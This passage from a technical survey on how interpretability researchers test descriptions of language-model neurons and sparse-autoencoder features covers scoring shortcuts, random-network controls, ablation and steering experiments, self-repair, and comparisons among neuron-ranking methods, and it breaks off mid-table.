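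Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code. Running a fixed version of that software on all 2,030 stored runs produced the same marks. It also reproduced the order in which Neuronpedia had stored the passages, which depends on $n$ and on the software's random seed. The reconstruction is therefore very probably right. Newer software has a similar flaw. Chen rebuilt the method used by EleutherAI's current package and found that it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every silent passage, but in only 4.3% of active ones. A rule that checks only that token scores 0.978.

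### Always predicting the centre token

Cutting passages around the peak also gives away answers in simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token. A rule can predict 1 for the middle token of every passage and 0 for all the others. Let $\pi$ be the share of all tokens that are in the middle of a passage. Let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the activations on those middle tokens divided by their average, $\mu$. If every other token has an activation of exactly zero, the covariance between the rule's predictions and the activations is $\pi(1-\pi)\mu$. The variance of the predictions is $\pi(1-\pi)$, and the variance of the activations is $\pi\mu^2(1-\pi+\kappa^2)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

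$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

With 17-token passages, $\pi = 1/17$. A value of 0.5 for $\kappa$ is realistic, because it is what one gets from 20 active passages with equal peaks and five silent ones: the average is 0.8 of the peak and the standard deviation is 0.4. Then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{16/17}{16/17 + 1/4}} = \sqrt{\frac{64}{81}} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

This would be an excellent simulation score for a real description, but the formula does not use a description or even the words in the passages.

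Real activations don't meet the assumption, because the tokens next to the peak are often active too. For the first 50 features in the SAE, the middle token accounted for 68% of the total activation on average. In the random sample of 500 features, 91.3% of active passages peaked in the middle, and the centre rule had an average correlation of 0.732. In the Gemma runs, where passages are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, the rule scored 0.003.

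OpenAI's original data for GPT-2 XL have a different weakness. Each neuron's test set mixes passages that activate it strongly with random ones, so a scorer that can tell the two kinds apart can get a decent score without knowing anything about individual tokens. On 400 neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. A scorer would not have the true activations, so 0.288 is an upper limit for predictions that give every token in a passage the same value. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order.

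A description that correctly names the subject of the strongest passages deserves some credit for telling them apart from random ones. The difficulty is that a single correlation doesn't show how much of the credit is of this kind. Chen splits it into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ measures how well the predictions follow the activations within passages, and $r_b$ measures how well the passages' average predictions follow their average activations. $B$ is the share of the activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term is zero for a scorer that recognises only the subject of a passage, so a high first term shows that the description helped to find the right tokens.

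### Whether scorers use these shortcuts

A rule that counts marks can outscore a language model even if the model never counts them. Chen checked whether the models used the marks by comparing active passages from the same run. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model released in 2025, accepted passages with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other active passages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was about 4 points and could be due to chance. Gemini's difference may arise because passages that peak away from the middle are harder to judge, but then Llama should have had more trouble with them too. Neither model was less likely to accept active passages that had $n$ marks, so neither seems to have used the count.

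Chen also removed the shortcut. No rule that looks only at the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is zero if active and silent passages have the same distribution of marks and 1 if their marks never coincide. Chen copied the marks of active passages onto silent ones, which brought the count rule down to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, run again on both versions, had scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by only −0.001. Gemma 3 27B improved by 0.028, though a quarter of its replies were unusable.

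Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every explanation-free rule under consideration and the score with a shuffled description (one that belongs to a different feature) does not. By that standard, Llama's score fails on the original passages and clears the baseline on the corrected ones, although Llama did equally well on both. A scorer may therefore have used the description even when its score is below the baseline, but the level of the score can't show that it did.

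Shuffling the descriptions is a more direct test because it leaves the passages unchanged. Chen mainly used Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text, and new passages with no position shortcut. The passages were 64 tokens of ordinary web text, cut at a random distance from the peak. On 49 features, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within passages. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models used the descriptions, so a simulation score on passages like these can measure something about the descriptions.

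Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, averaging 0.478. A further experiment suggests that this was due to the length of the passages rather than their centred peaks. Chen cut the same occurrences to 17 or 64 tokens, with the peak in the middle or at a random position. Short passages raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006. Simulation scores are therefore not comparable between studies that use passages of different lengths, even if neither study contains a shortcut.

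A model trained on such passages might still learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored passages of 360 features to predict which tokens are active. On new features it reached a correlation of 0.526. The same encoder trained without any descriptions reached 0.438, which is 83% of that. Some of the correlation without descriptions must come from token position, and some probably comes from the text, because certain kinds of token activate features more often than others. Trained scorers such as the one Choi and colleagues used may have the same problem, although Chen did not test theirs.

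None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Ranking the 49 features by Jev's score gave fairly similar results on the stored and new passages (a rank correlation of 0.73). The stored ranking agreed less with the ranking by the centre rule (0.51). Chen had decided in advance to report harm only if the stored ranking agreed more closely with the centre rule's ranking than with the new one. It isn't clear that this test could have detected harm, though. When Chen deliberately added a position cue for half of the features, the test detected no harm in 200 attempts. The added cue had hardly changed the ranking, so the attempts didn't show how the test would respond to a real reordering.

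Chen also checked a published comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who had found that a larger SAE for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than a smaller one. The count rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed the published gap. Correcting the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by just 0.004. However, Llama's scores were slightly higher for the smaller SAE with or without the correction, so the experiment didn't reproduce the published ordering.

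### Features of a random network

Chen's baselines use the unchanged network and ignore the description. Other researchers keep the usual descriptions but replace part of the model with random numbers. If the scores stay high after this replacement, they can't be evidence that training produced the features.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the internal states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three other versions. Two had random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained weights. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start, and the other randomised them too. The third version used the models' original weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

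In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. The random versions of the smallest model did comparatively badly, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that description scores easily separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector scored close to chance. Because the same software had prepared the control's passages, this indirectly suggests that Llama was not getting high scores from the way the passages were marked.

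The control also suggests where the random networks' scores come from. As long as each token has a fixed vector, a random network scrambles that vector in the same way every time, so the token remains recognisable. The same holds for anything that the input represents as a sum of a few directions. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zero activations and the columns of $D$ are directions, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

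$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are new but the sparse activations $z$ are the same, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with these steps preserved the sparse structure and perhaps increased it, but they don't claim to know which effect matters most in the Pythia models.

The features they found in random networks are mostly simple. One fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". To measure this, Heap and colleagues took a feature's strongest passages and calculated the share $p_t$ of the total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

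$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but remained low in the random networks. In the random networks, descriptions scored worse the more tokens a feature responded to. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions.

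### Does this condemn the metric?

One response is that the metric worked as intended. If a feature fires on the word "papers", a description that mentions the word is correct and should score highly, whether or not the network has learned anything. Fuzzing was not meant to measure how sophisticated a feature is. On this view, the mistake is using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a trained model uses. Heap and colleagues take a similar position, calling such scores useful but insufficient.

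The simplicity of the features is probably only part of the explanation for the scores, because some of the descriptions that Heap and colleagues print are poor. One feature of a random network fires on the fragment "lat", in strings such as "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Its description begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which would fit a large share of English text. If descriptions like this one scored well, the metric was rewarding vagueness. The printed examples come without individual scores, so they don't show whether this happened. Shuffling the descriptions among the random network's features would test it. The scores should drop sharply if simple features have accurate descriptions, but stay about the same if the descriptions are merely broad.

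### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the encoder vectors, which determine when features fire, at random values in one version and did the same to the decoder vectors in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could move during training only if their cosine similarity to their random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

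Korznikov and colleagues described 200 features from each SAE, using the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, and tested each description on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 random passages where it was inactive. For one common type of SAE, average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. They conclude that high scores don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

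The conclusion is sound, but the soft-frozen result is weaker support for it than it seems. The test only concerns when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder in that version is free to learn. The decoder vectors also have plenty of room to learn, so they aren't very random either. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random vectors in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

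A random encoder is the better control for an input-side description. With this control, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect a difference. That is still a lot for features whose triggers were not trained, and some of them seemed to have an abstract meaning. But the model itself was trained, and random directions in a trained model can pick out similar texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the near-equality between trained and random SAEs applies to particular scores at particular layers, and shouldn't be read as showing that the two are equivalent in general.

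### When the settings matter more than the SAE

Trained and untrained SAEs can score so similarly that ordinary choices in the test matter more than the difference between them. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every metric and in both models they studied. In the larger model, Apertus-8B, the type of SAE mattered most for detection, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the choice of texts accounted for 50%.

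Some of the variation between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for legal language may have no clear pattern in computer code. That can't explain the difference between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict. Changing the explainer had less effect. With Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers, lasting differences between features accounted for 75% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia-160M and 85% on Apertus-8B. They accounted for only 30% and 13% of the variation in fuzzing scores.

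Differences between types of SAE depended on the metric. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores of two types differed by 0.44 standard deviations, the largest gap in the study, while their fuzzing scores were nearly the same. A researcher could therefore report whichever metric favours a new design. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal this inconsistency, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

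The study covers three fairly similar types of SAE, one layer in each model and a single scorer, so its percentages would change with a different selection. Adding an SAE with a random encoder, for example, would probably make SAE type look much more important. The method also can't detect shortcuts like those Chen found. A flaw present in every setting raises all the scores together without adding to the variation between them, so stable scores can still be a poor measure of the descriptions.

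### Controls for a reported score

A study that reports description scores needs several controls, because each one catches a different problem.

| Control | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The best explanation-free rule, scored on the same passages | The way the test was built could produce the score by itself |
| Descriptions shuffled among the features | The scorer succeeds without the right description |
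| Silent passages with marks copied from active ones | The marks give away the answer in fuzzing |
| Passages cut at random distances from the peak | The position of the peak gives away the answer in simulation |
| A separate score for predictions within passages | The scorer recognises the subject but not the token |
| A random network, or an SAE with a random encoder | The score doesn't depend on anything learned |
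| Several random draws and more than one collection of texts | The result is specific to one sample |

Newly cut passages must also keep GPT-2's special start-of-text token. The model's internal state at the first position is abnormally large, and without the token an ordinary word occupies that position. For the typical feature, the recalculated activations had a correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when Chen included the token, but only 0.08 when Chen left it out.

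Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for repeated draws. At least half of the variation in scores should come from lasting differences between features, and the top features in two draws should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. They recommend varying the random draw first because this takes the fewest resources and the draw often causes the most trouble.

The shuffled control also takes little compute, but it is easy to pass if the replacement descriptions are unrelated to the feature. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" would easily beat one about Celtic languages, even though it leaves out the condition that matters. A harder version would swap in the description of a similar feature, or remove one detail at a time and measure how far the score falls. If removing "after 'don't' or 'won't'"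 didn't change the score, the test would give no evidence for that part of the description.

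## Testing an explanation by changing the component

The tests so far concern only when a component is active. Researchers test whether it also affects the model's output by changing its activation. The result can show that the component is necessary for some behaviour, meaning the behaviour fails without it, or sufficient, meaning that activating it is enough to produce the behaviour. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when two features each promote "Paris" strongly enough for the model to output it.

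### Removing a component's contribution

Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the component's contribution. But a neuron whose activation is around 5 on all text supplies a constant that later layers may depend on, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the neuron's description. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another input chosen at random.

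With an SAE feature, there is also the SAE's error to deal with. Replacing the model's state with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature would remove two things at once, the feature and everything the SAE failed to capture. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding the error back. Setting feature $i$ to a value $\alpha$ then changes the state $h$ to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

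With $\alpha = 0$ this is ablation, and with a large $\alpha$ it is steering.

Zero and mean ablation also differ in how much information they remove, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

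$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the false statement's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 3, mean ablation gives doses of −0.5 and +0.5. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same neuron correctly and still reach different conclusions.

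### Steering and interchange

Researchers test sufficiency by steering, either fixing the activation at a high value, as in the formula above, or adding a multiple $c$ of the feature's direction to the state at every token. The relative size of this addition depends on the length of the state vector. A coefficient of 10 is a substantial change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average length is about 35 at one middle layer, but negligible in Qwen3-1.7B, where the average is about 1,577.

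In an interchange, researchers copy an activation from one input's run into another's. For example, they might run the model on "The city of Tokyo is located in the country of", save some activations, and insert them while it completes the same sentence about Paris. If the model now answers "Japan", but still answers "French" when the same components are replaced in a prompt about the language spoken in Paris, those components carry the city's country but not its language. The model produces the inserted activations naturally, although their combination with the rest of its state may be new. When Huang and colleagues used interchanges to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, they found little causal evidence for even the most confident descriptions.

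| Intervention | New activation | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The behaviour depends on the component's contribution in that context |
| Mean ablation | The component's average | The behaviour depends on how the activation varies between inputs |
| Interchange | The value on another input | The component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs |
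| Steering | A value the researcher chooses | Activating the component is enough to produce the effect at that strength |

### Matching descriptions to steered text

None of these procedures involves a description yet. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring to connect the two. The model continues a set of prompts with and without steering, and a judge (another language model) reads the results. With $z$ for the description, $i$ for a steered text and $g$ for an unsteered one, the score is the average gain in the description's log probability:

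$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

If the judge assigns the description "words about reputation" 100 times as much probability after reading the steered text, that text adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the score.

Very strong steering can make a model repeat one word over and over, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal steering strength, measured by how far the steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, descriptions of a trained SAE's features scored higher than both descriptions of a random SAE's features and descriptions assigned to the wrong features.

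In newer versions of the test, the judge compares texts. In *SAEExplainer*, the judge sees three sets of steered texts, one from the feature and two from random features, and picks the set that fits the description, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Random features are an easy contrast, because even the description "politics" would probably be enough to pick out the trade-war feature's texts about war. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on SAE research, uses a harder contrast. Its judge rates three unlabelled texts in shuffled order: one without steering, one steered with the feature, and one steered with a random direction of the same size. It separately rates how strongly the concept appears and how well the text still does what the prompt asked, and it flags text that has collapsed. Liu and colleagues intervene only in contexts where the feature already fires,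 which is closer to the feature's normal role than forcing it on after a bland opening such as "I think".

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering avoids the illusions that come from using a single dataset, and that success would confirm a feature's true label. That goes too far, since steering the trade-war feature would leave "business competition" untested. They also choose the steering strength separately for each feature, from 100 to 575, by maximizing a rating that partly depends on whether the concept appears. They check the choice on held-out responses, so the result isn't just luck, but it shows only that steering works at some strength.

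### Other components may compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another attention layer's effect grew and made up for part of the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found backup heads in a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When researchers ablated certain attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, heads that had contributed little before took over some of the work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied such repair more widely and found it imperfect and noisy. A small effect after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does little in the intact model.

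Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component can seem to compensate for a removed one while following the same rule as before. This mechanism is simpler than having backups that activate only when another component is removed. Suppose one component adds 10 to a token's score, and a later component always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first component loses the 10 but also cancels the subtraction of 3, so the score falls by 7.

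To test this, they asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference in score between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers gave these core neurons different doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other neurons and directions further on. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal has fallen far enough. A component with a fixed rule should follow a straight line:

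$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they work against the core in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin in favour of the right verdict by 2.1 before any intervention, and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers reversed the core's signal far enough. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

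This is good evidence that much apparent repair is opposition that was already there, but it doesn't show that backups never switch on. The researchers chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for "true" or "false", and five doses are too few to rule out a gradual switch. In the GPT-2 task, three of the ten heads they could test didn't follow the line.

Removing several components together can reveal a contribution that single ablations hide, if the comparison is fair. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B on a task where the prompt assigns a label word to each pair of trigger words, and the model has to find the pair and give its label. They selected nine SAE features that were active on almost every example. Zeroing all nine at the last token of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to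 18.4%. Zeroing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. The selected features therefore matter a great deal as a group, but the result doesn't show which of them are individually necessary.

### The effect may depend on the context

A feature's decoder vector never changes, so ablating the feature always moves the state along the same line. Later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues measured how different. For each feature they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active and compared the model's token scores under the full SAE reconstruction with those under the same reconstruction minus the feature. This gives one vector of score changes, $\Delta_c$, for each context $c$. Their simplest measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between contexts:

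$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

If $C$ is close to 1, removing the feature changes the output in the same way everywhere, as one would expect from a description like "promotes words about war". This was rare. Among 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in, only 25 had a single consistent direction, and about 19% had effects confined mostly to a few directions. Among the 239 cases of features linked to copying, looking up labels, applying rules and translating, across the three SAEs, three had a single direction, three were confined to a few, and the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the categories.

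The measure may exaggerate the scatter, because it gives contexts in which ablation hardly changed anything the same weight as those in which it changed a lot, and very small changes may well point in erratic directions. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. But the result makes sense for copying features. A feature that helps the model copy should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on token scores should differ even though its function is the same. A fair test of the description "copies an earlier word" would check whether ablation lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy, since testing for one fixed set of promoted tokens would wrongly reject the description.

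### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) object that researchers usually validate a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, they vary the strength, steer several features together, and compare the results with those from steering in random directions.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top-activating texts often open with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label also described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should keep disclaimers common and suppressing it should reduce them. At each of five steering strengths, they asked the model eight questions like "Are you sentient?" 12 times each, for 96 answers per strength. In the table, diversity is the ratio of distinct words to all words,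 relative to unsteered text. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no run of five words and at least 60% of its words are distinct.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken by the standard check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

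At +500, the model mostly stopped disclaiming and wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines like "I ponder on the nature of thought". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only what the feature does in its usual range, and that the contemplative voice is a second form of the same direction.

The absence of disclaimers at +1000 adds little to this, because no answer at that strength was intact. The study dismisses a similar drop for another feature because the text had broken down. The case therefore depends on the results at +500, where 12 of the 96 answers were intact.

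Another, simpler explanation is that the label was wrong from the start. The researchers gave the feature's four most strongly activating texts to two language models without saying where the texts came from. Both models described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature does represent introspective reflection, one would roughly predict that amplifying it would make the model write like a philosopher.

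Suppressing a Gemma-2-2B feature labelled as combining AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans gives cleaner text. At a coefficient of −200, diversity stayed at 0.98 and 89% of the answers were intact. Answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The "we" voice didn't simply replace the disclaimers, since 61.1% of the answers had both. It is a real effect that the label doesn't predict, but the label does predict the fall in disclaimers, so it seems incomplete rather than wrong.

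### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then tested three features in Qwen3-1.7B for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed one of them at −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three at −500, the model wrote recipes with the usual headings but invented codes like "Vc. 100+" under them, and its explanation of a car engine repeated "high-pressure".

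Three pushes are bigger than one, however. The three directions are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the sum of three vectors of length 1 has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The combined push at −500 is therefore about as long as a single push at −956. To find out whether size alone explained the damage, the researchers compared it with one feature at −1000 and with 50 random directions at −1000. They matched the conditions on distortion, which they measured by how much longer the state became and by its cosine similarity to the original state. For a push of length $c$ at right angles to a state of length $n$, these two numbers are

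$$\sqrt{1 + c^2/n^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2/n^2}}$$

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given state, so a push of the same length along it distorts the state by about the same amount. As a further control, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, each chosen so that its combined push had the same length.

| Condition | Change in length | Cosine | Texts with placeholder codes | Flagged by the standard check | Diversity |
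|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | not reported | not reported | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

The placeholder codes are much more common with the three features than with random directions, so the size of the change doesn't explain them. But this measure is narrow and favours the three features, because the detector looks for the kind of code that their texts happened to contain, including "Vc." followed by a number. On the standard check, random directions and the other sets of three did more damage than the three features. So in Qwen, these features are unusual only in how they break unrelated tasks.

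The other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random directions were nearly harmless on unrelated tasks, with no texts flagged and a diversity of 0.90. Suppressing three features lowered diversity to 0.30, and suppressing a single feature with a push of the same length lowered it to 0.27. The direction clearly mattered, but combining features had no effect beyond making the push bigger. In Gemma, amplifying features caused the damage. Amplifying three features at +200 broke 58.3% of texts, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size.

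Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three Qwen features as individually replaceable but jointly necessary. The experiment doesn't quite test necessity, because steering at −500 is not the same as removing a feature. An SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero, and removing the feature means subtracting only the activation it has. In this study, the largest difference in any feature's average activation between introspective and practical answers was about 32. Steering at −500 therefore probably pushes the features far below zero, into states that the model never produces on its own. The right test would be to set all three activations to zero, as Hoang and colleagues did with their nine features.

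### Why the standard checks missed broken text

The standard check that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. "High-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure" passes because "and" separates the repetitions. When the researchers amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, the check flagged none of the texts on unrelated tasks, although none was intact and their diversity was about a third of normal.

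Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text is improbable. The check failed here because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. It rejected the contemplative answers, which were 6.8 times as surprising as normal text, and accepted another feature's output, which was only 1.3 times as surprising but consisted of single words separated by commas.

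The researchers searched 50 Qwen features for similar changes of voice, using a rule that combined the two checks. The rule flagged only that second feature, but it would have missed their main example too, so the search doesn't show how common such changes are. The diversity measure isn't fully calibrated either. The researchers chose the cut-off for intact text by inspection, and no human raters have checked it. Even so, any steering result that relied only on a check for loops needs to be re-examined.

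### When "no effect" means a faulty experiment

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested SAE features in a toy network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. The features were known in advance, so Bal could tell when an experiment gave a wrong answer.

One error came from a missing minus sign. Bal matched each known feature to the most similar SAE direction and ignored the sign, since a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. The steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In one check, the matched direction pointed opposite to the feature, so steering drove the feature's output below zero. The ReLU at the end of the network turned this into zero, which was also the output before steering, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive. The mistake was exposed because the test had a known answer,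 but in a real language model the same result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the feature does nothing.

Ablating a component can also have no effect because the component was already inactive. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 matched features never fired when the network's corresponding feature was present, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Bal describes these in the abstract as features that had passed the usual similarity threshold, but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 was above it. In a later run with fixed settings, 18 features passed and 3 of those never fired. It is therefore unclear how large the problem is, but it is easy to catch by recording how often the component fires during the experiment.

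Even a good SAE had two such cases, for a reason that better training wouldn't remove. The network had stored some pairs of features as opposite ends of one line, and the SAE learned a single direction for each pair. That direction fires for only one member of the pair, so ablating it had no effect on the other. But steering it with a negative activation, which the SAE itself can't produce, raised the other member's output by 203 or 310 times as much as it moved the remaining outputs on average. Someone who relied on steering alone would wrongly conclude that the SAE feature represents that member.

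### When an intervention counts for or against a description

Changing a component's activation directly tests only claims about how the component affects the model's output. To test a claim about which inputs activate the component, researchers have to change the text and measure the activation.

An effect supports an output-side description if the description predicted it before the experiment and competing descriptions did not. The text must also remain coherent by a measure that catches recycled phrases, and random directions and unrelated features should fail to produce the effect at the same level of distortion. The evidence is stronger if the effect appears at strengths the component reaches naturally, and stronger still if ablating the component in contexts where it fires weakens the behaviour that steering produces. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths may be useful for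 controlling the model, but it is weak evidence of what the component normally does.

If changing a component has a coherent effect other than the one its description predicts, that counts against the description. Finding no effect counts against it only if the component was active before the ablation, or if the steering used the right sign and enough strength. The same code should also be able to detect a known effect. Even then, an ablation that has no effect refutes only the claim that the component is necessary, since other components may have compensated. Incoherent output is not evidence for or against the description, because a badly damaged model stops producing almost any kind of text, including disclaimers and recipes, whatever the component does.

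## Agreement among methods, scores and human judges

The correct explanation is known for almost no component, so researchers often check one method against another. If two methods pick the same neurons for a concept, or two tests favour the same descriptions, each result seems to support the other. The strength of that support depends on how often the two would agree by chance and whether both could have made the same mistake.

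### Methods that rank neurons by a concept

Some methods start from a concept instead of a component. They take words labelled with a concept such as "past tense" and rank every neuron in a layer by how closely its activation follows the label. Researchers usually graded these rankings by training a small classifier on only the top-ranked neurons and measuring how well it recognised the concept.

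In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that this grade depends heavily on the classifier. They ranked neurons in a multilingual version of BERT for grammatical properties such as tense and gender, using 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one type of classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. Random neurons can also get a good grade. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech. Accuracy was 92% with 100 random neurons out of 768, compared with 95–98% with neurons that a method had selected.

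Fan and colleagues therefore replaced the grade with a measure of agreement among methods. They assumed that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by one, and compared six methods on BERT and two similar models. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 numbers in the model's internal state at a layer, not an MLP neuron. They measured the overlap between two methods' lists of top neurons by intersection over union, and scored each method by its average overlap with the others. The table gives the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

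| Method | How it ranks neurons | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
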